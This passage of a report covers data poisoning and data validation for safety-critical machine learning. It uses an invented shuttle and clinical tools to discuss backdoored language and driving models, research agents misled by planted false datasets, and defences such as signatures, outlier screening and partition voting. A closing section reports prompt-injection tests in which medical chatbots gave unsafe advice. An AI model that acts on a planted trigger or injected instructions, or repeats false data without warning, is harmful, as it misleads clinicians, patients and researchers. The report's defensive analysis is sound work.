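L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 if the clean task is unrelated to the poisoned one to 1 if it is the same. The constant a represents how hard it is to train the model to associate the trait with the task, and c represents the same for the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

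The formula matches the general pattern but not every result. In one test, about 50,000 poisoned examples were enough to teach another small model the trait without any clean data, which doesn't fit the formula. Clarke and colleagues also tested only small models and fine-tuning, with poison they made themselves. Other studies they cite found that clean data weakens some kinds of poison or has little effect.

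For the shuttle's developers, this means that testing a supplier's images in isolation could be misleading. A detector trained only on 500 suspicious images might show no sign of a backdoor, even though training on those images plus the developers' own 20,000 might produce one.

### Medical misinformation

Poisoned training data can make a language model that advises clinicians harmful even without a trigger. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of a model's training tokens. Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, but scores on standard medical benchmarks did not change. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* also reports that models fine-tuned on poisoned data scored about as well as others on medical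 benchmarks.

The share is about six times what Souly and colleagues needed for their largest model, but the two experiments measured different things. Alber and colleagues tried to make a model's ordinary answers less accurate. The increase is modest, but any user who asks about an affected subject could receive bad advice, even if no attacker is involved at the time of use.

Misinformation should be easier to find than a backdoor, because a tester who asks about the right subject can see the error. Goh and colleagues argue that many medical benchmarks mainly test the recall of facts, and that poisoning is more likely to show when a model has to work through a realistic case. The claim about realistic cases seems plausible for misinformation if the cases cover the affected subjects, but it is much less convincing for a backdoor, since a case without the trigger would get a normal answer.

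For clinical tools that retrieve documents or act as agents, data poisoning is often a less pressing threat than hostile instructions in the text they read during use, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*.

### Backdoors in driving systems

Some driving systems predict the next few moments of video and use the prediction to plan the vehicle's path. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) fine-tuned such a system on 28,130 short clips, about 5% of them altered. The altered clips taught the system that one kind of oncoming delivery rider vanishes from the road. When no such rider was present, its predictions and planned paths were about as good as those of a system fine-tuned on clean clips.

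When the rider appeared, the system predicted an empty road in 92.5% of tests. In 90.3%, it planned to keep going when it should have slowed or stopped. Both errors occurred in 86.2%. The path planner had learned only from unaltered driving data, so its fault came from the video predictor.

The vanishing rider may not explain all of the unsafe planning. If all three rates cover the same tests, the rider remained visible in the predicted video in 7.5% of them, and the system still planned to keep going in more than half of those. The predictor may have passed on false information that did not appear in its video, or the planner may sometimes ignore riders anyway. The main tests required the rider to be in all four frames the system received, and they were run on recorded scenes with an artificial rider, not in a moving car.

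Other researchers have tried triggers in the physical world. *FIGhost* (2025) reports a backdoor in traffic-sign recognition that worked on real signs and that several possible defences failed to stop. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) covers both digital and physical tests, and notes that such backdoors don't affect scores on clean validation data. In these studies too, the researchers controlled the training data. The results show that a camera can pick up a trigger in the street, which tests on edited images can't establish, but they are not evidence of attacks on vehicles in service.

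### False datasets that AI agents find

False data can also mislead an AI system trained on sound data. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested AI agents that search for public datasets and analyse them. They call the threat indirect data poisoning, although it affects data the system fetches during use and does not change the model.

Researchers altered real datasets on five subjects, including the safety of autonomous vehicles, and added misleading documentation. They then asked agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to research each subject, without mentioning any dataset. The agents retrieved the false data in 84% of 450 runs, and in 49.56% of all runs the final report contained false findings without any warning. The agents flagged a problem in only 27 runs, and in 23 of those they attributed it to an honest error. The attack worked least often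 on vehicle safety (36%), perhaps because some of the researchers' questions on that subject drew attention to differences in how crashes are reported.

Some agents retrieved both the genuine and the false dataset, then criticised the genuine one, repeating objections from the false dataset's documentation. In a second set of runs, a structured check of where each dataset came from eliminated the cases in which the attack succeeded completely.

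Gyevnár and colleagues describe the scenario as "so far unobserved". They kept the false datasets in private repositories, where nobody else could download them, and made them look public to the agents. The agents' search tool covered only four data-sharing sites, which may have made the false data easier to find than it would be on the open web.

If the shuttle's developers asked such an agent how often people cross the town's roads at night, a false dataset could lead it to give them the wrong operating shares. The developers might then collect too few night images and weight their test results incorrectly, even if every image they collected was genuine.

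## Protecting training data from tampering

Somebody may falsify data before the shuttle's developers receive them, or alter good data they have already stored. Vetting and screening help against falsified deliveries, while hashes, signatures and access controls protect stored data. The NSA and its partners, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), cover both threats in their May 2025 guidance. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* lists defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure among the guidance's intended readers.

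The table puts the main steps in order for the invented shuttle, with one fault that could get past each of them.

| Step | For the shuttle | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and vet sources | Buy images only from suppliers who can say where and when they took each one | An honest supplier passes on a tampered image |
| Record provenance | Log the camera, date, street, annotator and every edit | Someone enters false details |
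| Fix the version | Compute a hash of every image and label file | An attacker who changes a file also replaces its hash |
| Sign it | The data manager signs the list of hashes | The data already contain poison |
| Restrict changes | Annotators can propose new labels but not overwrite old ones | An authorised person misuses their access |
| Screen | Search for duplicates, wrong labels and unusual images | The poison resembles ordinary images |
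| Train | Check the signature, then train on exactly that version | Someone tampers with the training software |
| Test | Measure the miss rate in each condition on separately collected images | No test image contains the trigger |
| Keep a clean version | Store earlier signed datasets and the models trained on them | The poison is older than the oldest stored version |

### Sources and provenance

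Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the images. If the owner of a website lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. The NSA calls this split-view poisoning and estimates that controlling enough images to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M. A cheap defence is for whoever compiles the list to publish a hash of each image, and for developers to discard any download that doesn't match.

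Wikipedia has a different weakness because it publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit a page just before the snapshot, so that the published copy includes the false text even if another editor later removes it from the site. The NSA suggests that Wikipedia and similar sites copy pages in a random order, or freeze edits long enough to review them.

Data gathered from the open web are harder to protect because no trusted original exists to compare them with. The NSA suggests accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would be hard for an attacker to arrange. However, this rule would also discard most genuine pictures of rare events, which may appear on only one site. The NSA advises organisations not to use such data if they can't check them properly.

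Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people have done to them. The NSA recommends keeping it in a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't change old ones. If the shuttle's developers crop an image, they store the cropped version as a new entry and describe the change. If they later learn that an attacker broke into a supplier's computers, they can find every image from that supplier and every model trained on those images.

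Developers who start from someone else's pretrained model often can't inspect its training data. The NSA advises them to ask the provider to certify that the data contained nothing known to be compromised. The certificate is useful, but it doesn't cover poisoned data that nobody has discovered.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Changing a single pixel in an image gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. A simple checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker can adjust a file until its checksum matches.

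The shuttle's developers could compute a hash for each of their 20,000 images, together with its labels. The list of hashes would take up about 640 kilobytes, and a hash of that list would identify the version of the dataset. If somebody deleted the box around one pedestrian, the hash of the list would change, and comparing the new list with the old one would show which image's entry had changed.

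An attacker who can replace both the images and the list could defeat this check. A digital signature prevents that. The data manager's software combines the hash of the list with a private key, a secret number that only the manager holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing a valid signature requires the private key. The NSA wants the original data signed, and each revision signed by the person who made it, with methods that would withstand attack by a quantum computer. It also wants developers to verify the database's certificate at the start of each training run, and to abort the run and audit the whole database if the check fails.

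Like a checksum, a valid signature shows only that the data have not changed, not that they were sound when signed. A signed batch could still contain the misleading street lamps or a supplier's clean-label poison. A signature also doesn't help if an attacker steals the private key or if the keyholder is the attacker. The NSA's ledger is meant to stop any one party from changing data undetected, so it makes sense that the people who edit the shuttle's labels should not hold the key that approves a release.

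### Looking for outliers

Signatures can't reveal poisoned data that was there from the start, so someone has to examine the contents of the dataset. The NSA recommends doing this before every process that adjusts the model, including fine-tuning. For web-scale datasets, it calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and does not prescribe a method.

Some methods use the model's own internal representations. As a network processes an image, it turns the pixels into lists of numbers, and the last of these lists reflects the features on which the network bases its answer. A trigger that strongly influences the answer may shift this list in a similar way for every image that contains it. Methods based on spectral signatures search for such a shift. For each class of image, they find the direction v in which the representations vary most, and give image i a score of

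sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

where rᵢ is the image's representation and r̄ is the average for its class. Developers then remove the images with the highest scores. A related method, activation clustering, splits each class into two groups of similar representations and treats the smaller group as suspect.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested activation clustering against clean-label backdoors in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Clustering cut the success rate of one attack from 91% to 4%. Another attack, which plants the trigger in carefully chosen images, succeeded 89% of the time with clustering and 90% without it.

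An outlier test can find only poisoned data that stands out. Clean-label attacks often change each image only slightly, so a poisoned image's representation may lie well within the normal spread for its class. A stricter threshold then removes many clean images along with the poisoned ones, or instead of them. Han and colleagues cite a study in which people also did poorly, with 48 professional annotators missing over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct.

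Outlier tests can also damage a dataset that nobody has poisoned. Only 100 of the shuttle's 20,000 images show wet nights. Removing the most unusual 1% would delete 200 images, which could include every wet night. The detector would then probably miss more people in the condition where it already does worst. Before deleting anything, the developers should count the flagged images in each condition and look individually at those from rare conditions.

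### Using a few verified examples

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, compares each training image with a small set of images that an expert has verified. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, this set had 22 images, with two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisons. That is too few to train an ordinary classifier, so Han and colleagues first trained a network on a different collection, CIFAR-100, to place similar images close together. They then gave each unverified image i a poison score:

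score = Σ wⱼ × gⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(τ × sim(i, j))

Here gⱼ is 1 if verified image j is a poison and 0 if it is clean, and sim(i, j) measures how similar the two images are, with a maximum of 1. The constant τ determines how much more the closest matches count. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. An image equally similar to all 22 examples scores 2/22, or about 0.09. If τ is 13, one of the values in the paper, an image reaches 0.5 when its similarity to the two poisons is about 0.18 higher than its similarity to the clean examples.

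The researchers first tested SAGE against three clean-label attacks that make a model misclassify one chosen image, each at three strengths. They planted 500 poisoned images in each dataset, and SAGE found at least 480 of them on average in every setting. It removed 1.5 to 2% of the training set, and about a third to a half of the removed images were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15 to 100% of trials without a defence and in at most 5% with SAGE. Each setting had only 20 trials, so even zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

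Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points. The larger losses may come from differences in how the researchers trained the defended and undefended models. Removing images probably doesn't explain them, because accuracy fell just as much with a rival method that removed only about 200 images.

SAGE was weaker against backdoors. It reduced the success rates of four attacks from 90–94% to 13–46%, which would be far too high for a vehicle. A competing method, FLARE, reduced three of the four to 7–10%, but the resulting models classified only about half of ordinary images correctly. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found about half of the 250 poisoned images, and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%.

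The main difficulty in practice is finding the two confirmed poisons. If professional annotators miss most clean-label poison, a developer with no reason to suspect an attack is unlikely to find any. SAGE therefore seems most useful after an incident, when investigators have already traced a failure to a few images and want to find the rest. Han and colleagues have not tested SAGE against an attacker who makes the poisoned images less similar to each other, or in cases where a poisoned image is mistakenly verified as clean.

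The verified clean images also need to cover every class. When Han and colleagues chose the verified images at random, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, far more than with a balanced set. For the shuttle, the verified set should include clean images from all four conditions, or the method might discard images of wet nights, as an outlier test would.

Developers who have many examples of known attacks can instead train a conventional detector. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, did this with features from ImageBind, a general-purpose pretrained model. They evaluated 20 versions of the detector on 176,200 images and three types of attack. The best type of classifier also did well on face collections it had not trained on. Their design adds a detector for each new attack, so it may do little against an attack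 nobody has seen before.

### Checking medical claims

Screening text for a clinical model requires medical knowledge, but Goh and colleagues point out that the training sets are far too large for experts to read. Alber and colleagues, who ran the experiment with medical misinformation, instead used a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which drug treats which disease. Artsi and colleagues report that Alber and colleagues' filter caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

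The filter checks the model's answers and does not clean the training data, so it could catch a harmful answer whether misinformation, a backdoor or an ordinary error caused it. But its accuracy is limited by the graph, which may lack a new treatment or the right dose for a particular patient.

The 81.3% figure also depends on how common harmful answers were in the test. If half the test answers were harmful, the filter must have flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a clinic where only 1% of answers were harmful, about one flag in 24 would be correct, and staff might soon start ignoring the flags.

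In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Separate models that vote

Developers can also limit the damage from undetected poisoned data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into non-overlapping parts, trains a separate model on each, and uses the answer that gets the most votes. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding or deleting one example affects only one model's training data and changes at most one vote.

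Suppose the shuttle had 50 such models, and 38 of them found a pedestrian in an image while 12 did not. Twelve changed votes would still leave a majority of 26 to 24. Thirteen would produce a tie at 25 each. In general, if the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the answer is certain to survive this many added or deleted examples, rounded down:

(a − b) / 2 if ties go to the winner, or (a − b − 1) / 2 if they go against it

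For a vote of 38 to 12, this gives 13 or 12 additions or deletions. Editing an image counts as one deletion and one addition, because the edited version may end up in a different part, so the guarantee covers only six edited images. If an attacker can change only labels, and the developers assign each image to a part without using its label, each change affects one model and the answer survives 12 or 13 label changes.

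The guarantee holds even if the data already includes images added by an attacker, as long as there are at most 12. Removing them from the shuttle's data would not change the answer. The answer could still be wrong, however, because all 50 models could make the same mistake if none was trained on enough images of people with umbrellas.

These numbers are small compared with the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to put a backdoor in a language model. The figures 13 and 250 are not directly comparable, because 13 is only the number of added images that provably can't change one particular answer, and an attacker might need many more to change it. Still, a guarantee against 250 additions would take at least 500 models, and all 500 would have to agree. If developers divided the 260 billion training tokens of the largest model in that experiment among 500 models, each would get only 520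 million tokens.

Training on less data makes each model less accurate. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured the cost on 1.28 million small images in 1,000 classes:

| Number of models | Accuracy | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 3.7 hours | 29 seconds |
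| 16 | 18.3% | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds |

Wang and Feizi shortened training by using smaller networks for the smaller parts, but voting with 16 models was about eight times slower in use. Accuracy falls less on easier tasks. When they counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the top 100, accuracy fell only from 97% to 83%.

Voting can help even when an attacker adds more images than the guarantee covers. With 16 models, the guarantee covers at most eight added images. In a test with 32 poisoned images that had a large square patch as the trigger, voting reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 23%. With 384 poisoned images, however, the attack succeeded 97% of the time despite the vote.

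Levine and Feizi divided 39,209 road-sign images among 50 models, which classified test images by vote. The vote was correct for 89.2% of test images. For at least half of the test images, it was guaranteed to stay correct after up to 20 additions to or deletions from the training data. Adding models can weaken this protection, because each model trains on fewer images and the models disagree more often. With 100 models, accuracy fell to 55.9% and the corresponding guarantee fell to four additions or deletions.

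Accuracy would fall most in conditions the shuttle rarely encounters. With 50 models, each would train on about 400 images, and on average only two of those would show wet nights. The loss in accuracy could easily cause more missed pedestrians than the poisoning this defense guards against.

Accuracy falls much less if the developers trust the images but not the labels, for example because they took the pictures themselves and hired contractors to draw the boxes. All the models can then learn general visual features from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels need to be divided among them. In this way, 400 models classified 95.8% of Levine and Feizi's road signs correctly, and the classifications of at least half of the signs were guaranteed against 176 changed labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar recovery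 for models that classify linked records. With 100 models, accuracy was just over 20%, and additional training that partly makes up for the scarce labels generally raised it to 70 to 80%.

The standard guarantee assumes that changing one label is enough to flip a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many label changes are needed to flip each model's vote. If each of the shuttle's 50 models needed at least three, an attacker would have to change at least 39 labels to overturn the vote of 38 to 12. On CIFAR-10, ten models with this calculation tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels, in the median case, than 1,000 models without it. The calculation is exact for idealised networks of infinite width, so the result may not carry over fully to real networks.

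Voting is harder for language models, since a change to one word affects all the words after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) calculate how many training examples an attacker would have to change to alter any part of an answer, and how many to produce a particular harmful phrase. The second number is more useful for a clinical tool, because the same advice can be worded in many harmless ways. In tests with real backdoors, voting reduced the attacks' success rates from 40–48% to below 6%. Running many language models for every answer is slow, which Ghitu and Wicker describe as an unsolved problem.

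If a supplier's 500 images were all poisoned, a hash would spread them across the shuttle's 50 models, about ten to each, and the guarantee would offer no protection. The developers could instead assign each supplier's images to a single model, so that a dishonest supplier controlled only one vote however many images it sent. That would work only if the provenance records were reliable, and each model would also learn the peculiarities of its supplier's cameras and streets.

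### Returning to a clean version

When developers discover poisoned data, the most dependable remedy is to remove it and retrain from a version of the model saved before it was trained on that data. Continuing to train the affected model on clean data is less reliable because a backdoor may fade only slowly.

The NSA also suggests adding clean data during training to outnumber the poisoned examples, if there are few of them. In experiments by Souly, Clarke and their colleagues, however, extra clean data often did little to weaken a backdoor and sometimes strengthened it. Extra data may still be worth adding to fill gaps in coverage, but developers should not rely on it to counteract poisoned examples.

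Suppose the shuttle's developers signed version 6 of their dataset in March, added 500 images from a new supplier in April, and in June found a trigger in some of them. They could go back to version 6 and use the provenance records to restore everything added since then except the supplier's images. If the records were incomplete, they would have to discard all the additions. They would also need to check whether the supplier had sent anything before April.

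Retraining should start from random weights, or from a pretrained model that the poison never reached. Starting from the June model could carry the backdoor into its replacement. The developers also need to keep the training code and settings for each version. Levine and Feizi fix the order of the examples and the random numbers used in training, so that the same data always produce the same model. If the developers did this too, they could retrain on version 6 and compare the result with the model they stored in March. A difference would mean that something other than the signed data had changed, such as the software or the stored model.

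The developers then need to repeat the full set of tests on the retrained model, including tests with the trigger they found. They can add the trigger to images of pedestrians in all four conditions and compare the miss rate with the rate for the same images without it. A similar miss rate would be good evidence that this backdoor is gone, but the attacker may have planted another with a different trigger.

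## Checking files, records and text before a model uses them

The shuttle keeps receiving new files, such as route maps, camera calibrations and thresholds, after its developers have released a clean, well-tested model. A valid signature doesn't make such a file usable, because the sender may have signed a file that is missing half its rows or that the shuttle's software can't read. The receiving system therefore has to validate each file by testing it against explicit rules before a model uses it. A patient's record needs similar checks before a clinical model reads it.

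### Layers of checks

Suppose the invented shuttle receives a new route file every night, with one row for each of the 40 pedestrian crossings on its route. Each row gives the crossing's identifier, its distance along the route, the speed limit there, whether it has street lighting, and the hours the shuttle may use it. The checks run in the order shown, because a range check can't work on a speed that arrives as text.

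| Check | Rule for the route file | Example of a fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Format and type | Every row has five fields, and every speed is a number | A file cut off in the middle of a row |
| Size | The file has 30 to 60 rows | An empty file |
| Range and unit | Speed limits are from 1 to 8 metres per second | A limit of 18 km/h entered as 18 |
| Missing and duplicate values | No field is blank, and no identifier appears twice | One crossing listed with two different limits |
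| Agreement between fields | No unlit crossing is open to the shuttle after dark | Lighting updated but opening hours left as they were |
| Age | The file is less than 24 hours old | Last week's file, which omits new roadworks |
| Change | At most two crossings differ from the last accepted version | A query that skipped one street |

A range check catches only some unit errors. If limits are read in metres per second and someone enters a limit of 5 km/h as 5, the value is within the permitted range, but the shuttle would pass that crossing at 18 km/h. Storing the unit next to the number would help, as would comparing the limit with the previous night's.

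Filling in a missing value can be riskier than rejecting the row. Some models can't handle missing values, so engineers often substitute a default, and *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* warns that a carelessly chosen default can change the model's predictions unexpectedly. In a clinic, replacing a missing blood pressure reading with the average would make a patient who was never examined look healthy.

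Agreement between fields is harder to check because each value can be plausible by itself. For example, an age of two years and a weight of 80 kilograms are each plausible in a patient record, but one patient is very unlikely to have both.

Limits on how much a file can change before triggering a warning have to suit the file. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) gives example thresholds for automated data pipelines, which trigger a warning when a dataset loses 30% of its rows, grows by 500%, or has its share of missing values rise by 20 percentage points. With those thresholds, the route file could lose 11 of its 40 crossings without a warning.

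### Rules that software learns from data

Writing such rules by hand is slow when a table has hundreds of columns, so several companies have built tools that suggest them. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) introduced Google's approach, which treats the data that feed a model as seriously as its code. The tool drafts a schema, a list of what each column should contain, from a sample of accepted data. The schema can state a column's type, the share of rows in which it must appear, how many values it may hold and which values are allowed. Engineers correct the draft, and the tool then compares every new batch with it. Engineers can also limit how far a column's mix of values may differ from the training data or from the previous batch.

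*Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) describes a pipeline that can quarantine a batch that fails its checks and alert an engineer. This works only if failed batches usually contain real errors, and learned rules tend to be either too strict or too loose. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) gives an invented example of both problems at a booking company. Rules learned from past data reject a batch because it contains the country code "GER", which is rare but harmless, so the engineers let the batch through. But every booking in the batch has the same revenue, which none of the rules covers. A later program divides by the spread of the revenues, which is now zero, and crashes. Inspecting the data alone would not reveal that the program can't handle identical revenues.

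PrismaDV has a language model read the program that will use the data, work out what the program assumes about the data, and write checks for those assumptions. Chen and colleagues compared it with Google's TensorFlow Data Validation and Amazon's Deequ on 60 programs. They corrupted each batch of data and determined whether the corruption would harm each program, which gave 673 harmful cases and 827 safe ones.

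| Tool | Harmful cases accepted, of 673 | Safe cases rejected, of 827 |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 113 | 693 |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 217 | 475 |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140 | 276 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 305 | 112 |

The comparison puts the two older tools at a disadvantage, because every "safe" batch contained real errors that happened not to affect the program in question, and because engineers normally edit the suggested rules before using them. Still, nobody should rely on unedited rules to protect a safety-critical system.

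Chen and colleagues tested five versions of PrismaDV and ranked the GPT-5 version first by F1. But its published recall of 86.6% corresponds to the share of safe cases it accepted, and it caught only 55% of the harmful ones. Using the published counts to recalculate F1 for catching harmful cases puts the GPT-5 version last and the Gemini 2.5 Flash version first. This second ranking is more relevant to the shuttle, because an unnecessary rejection means a delay in the depot, while accepting a harmful file could lead to an injury.

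Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) report in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* that, at one large technology company, their method's alarms were correct 2.1 times as often as those of an earlier method.

### When training and use prepare data differently

A file can pass every check and still reach the model in the wrong form. Before an image reaches a model, software decodes the file, resizes the picture, orders the colour channels and scales the pixel values. Developers often write this software once for training and again for the finished product, and any difference between the two versions changes the model's input.

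*SysNoise* (2023) found that common software libraries decode the same JPEG file into slightly different pixel values, partly because some use a faster approximation, and that switching libraries between training and use lowered accuracy. *ML-EXray* (2021) examined cruder mistakes, including a different resizing method, colour channels in the wrong order, numbers on the wrong scale and rotated images. None of these produces an error message, because the model still receives an array of the right size.

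Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, measured how much the choice of resizing method can matter. Their model outlines a fetus's head in an ultrasound image so that software can calculate the circumference. They trained it on hospital images 1.5 times as wide as they are high, then applied it to upright images from a $1,350 handheld probe. Stretching these images to the shape the model expected squashed the head by a factor of about 2.3 in one direction. The average difference from the hospital's own measurement was 49.45 mm, for heads with an average circumference of 312 mm. When the researchers kept the image's shape and filled the empty space with black, the difference was about 17 mm. Cropping around the head and running the model again reduced it to 16.12 mm.

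The comparison covers only 18 patients, and part of the remaining difference comes from comparing two separate scans. But the effect of stretching is too large to ignore. No test on the original hospital images could have revealed it, because those images already had the right shape and stretching and padding gave identical results.

Hospital records can also differ between research and daily use. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) followed a model that predicts which patients will catch *C. difficile*, a bowel infection, during their stay. They had trained it on a research database, which receives records one day to one week late. The live version needed records within eight hours, so the hospital built a separate route for them. Staff sometimes backdate entries such as vital signs, so a research record can contain a reading that the live model would not yet have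 had.

The model's AUC was 0.778 on the previous year's research records and 0.767 in live use, a difference well within the margin of error. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted risk and what happened, worsened from 0.163 to 0.189, clearly more than chance would explain. To find the cause, the researchers later extracted the live year's records again from the research database. They concluded that differences between the two data routes explained most of the decline and that changes in patients and care explained little of it, even though the live year fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

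Comparing the values a model receives in training and in use can expose some mismatches. A Google team found that one text column was in lower case in live data but mixed case in training data, so the model was receiving values that were not in its training data. Converting the training data to lower case measurably improved the model. For images, the shuttle's developers could run the same 100 camera files through the training software and the shuttle's software and compare the resulting numbers. Given what happened with the handheld probe, they should include files from every camera the shuttle might carry.

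### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a program (a bot). Customers can use the resulting bot score to block requests. The model bases the score on traits, called features, listed in a file. In November 2025, a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version to its whole network at once so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

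At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers changed the database permissions. The query requested the columns of a certain table without specifying a database. This had not mattered before, because the query had access to only one. The change also gave it access to a second database, which held the underlying tables, so it returned duplicate rows. The file, which normally had about 60 features, now had more than 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, although the number of features more than tripled, and does not explain the discrepancy in its account.

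The software that read the file had reserved memory for at most 200 features. At about 11:20, the file began to exceed that limit. The newer version of the proxy (the program that passes requests between visitors and websites) crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked requests with low scores turned away many genuine visitors. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage analysis November 18 2025*, based on measurements from outside the network, is consistent with Cloudflare's account of the crashes.

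The engineers took more than two hours to focus on the file, partly because the failures came and went. The permissions change was reaching the database's many machines gradually. The query ran every five minutes, and it produced a bad file if it ran on a changed machine and a good file if it didn't. The whole network therefore failed, recovered and failed again. A faulty file normally causes a steady failure, whereas this pattern looked like an attack that came in waves. The company had recently seen large attacks, and its status page, which ran on separate equipment, happened to go down at the same time. Intermittent recovery also makes a repair hard to test, since any change made just before a good file arrives will appear to work.

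Eventually every machine produced bad files and the failure became constant. By 13:37, engineers were working to restore an earlier version of the file. They stopped production of new files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

Simple checks would have caught the file before it left the database. One could reject any file in which a feature appears twice. Another could compare the number of features with the limit of 200, which the receiving software enforced but the query did not. A third could compare the file with the previous version, provided the threshold was tight enough. The 500% growth threshold in the pipeline example would have missed a rise from 60 features to just over 200. Loading the file on a single test machine would also have caught the problem, without anyone having to predict what might be wrong.

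The newer proxy did check the size, and the check correctly failed. But the programmers had assumed the check would never fail, so the code could only crash. A rule is of little use in a safety-critical system unless engineers also decide how to respond when data break the rule.

The older proxy's response would be more dangerous in a vehicle. Its zero was a valid score, so downstream software couldn't detect that the model had failed. If the shuttle's detector couldn't load its configuration and returned an empty list of pedestrians, the braking software would receive the same input as on an empty street. The detector needs a separate output to show that it couldn't check for pedestrians.

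### Staged release and the last readable version

A second outage followed on 5 December 2025, when a change to a security tool, not an AI model, cut off 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. In both cases, Cloudflare had sent a change to the whole network within seconds, although it already released new software in stages. Cloudflare (2026) reported on 1 May that it had completed the work to prevent similar failures.

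The main remedy is to release most configuration changes, including data files, gradually. A new system called Snapstone packages a change, sends it to part of the network, monitors the results and automatically reverses the change if something goes wrong. Cloudflare's network also now refuses any feature file it can't read and keeps using the old one. If there is no old file, it lets traffic through without the bot model. Cloudflare estimates that the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

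These remedies would also suit the shuttle, with some changes. The operator could send a new threshold file to one shuttle first, and to the others a week later. But this would reveal only faults that appear during that week. Wet nights make up 3% of the shuttle's operation, so 50 hours of driving would include about an hour and a half of them, and a dry week would include none. The operator could therefore also test the new file on recorded wet-night images before releasing it.

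Automatic reversal also depends on what engineers monitor. Crashes in the newer proxy would have revealed the bad file, but the older proxy produced no errors, so engineers would have had to watch the scores and notice that they had all become zero.

Keeping the last readable version of a file is safe only while its contents are still accurate. An old list of bot features is slightly less effective, but an old calibration file may be completely wrong if a mechanic has just replaced the camera. The shuttle should accept an old file only if it is within a stated age and was made for the same equipment. The network keeps handling web traffic without its model, but a vehicle that needs its model to see pedestrians should not carry on without it. The right fallback depends on what the vehicle can still do safely.

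### Hostile instructions in text

A language model that advises clinicians or patients reads messages, records and web pages. Software can check that a message is in a valid format and not too long, but those checks don't show whether its content is true or whether someone wrote it to manipulate the model. Placing hostile instructions in text that a model will read is called prompt injection.

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested prompt injection in 216 simulated conversations between a patient and a model. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times on each of three small commercial models, both with and without an injection. In the 108 conversations with an injection, software altered the patient's third message before the model received it. Some injections used the patient's circumstances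 to make an unsuitable treatment seem reasonable, and others cited fabricated studies or guidelines.

The models then gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection (94.4%). Two of the models did so every time, and the third, Claude 3 Haiku, did so in 30 of 36 conversations. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 conversations. The models also gave unsafe advice in four of the 108 conversations without an injection. The study reports a success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36) for the most harmful scenarios, but there were five of those with nine runs each, or 45 runs. The study seems to have swapped the figures for the two highest levels of harm, so the correct rate is probably 93.3%.

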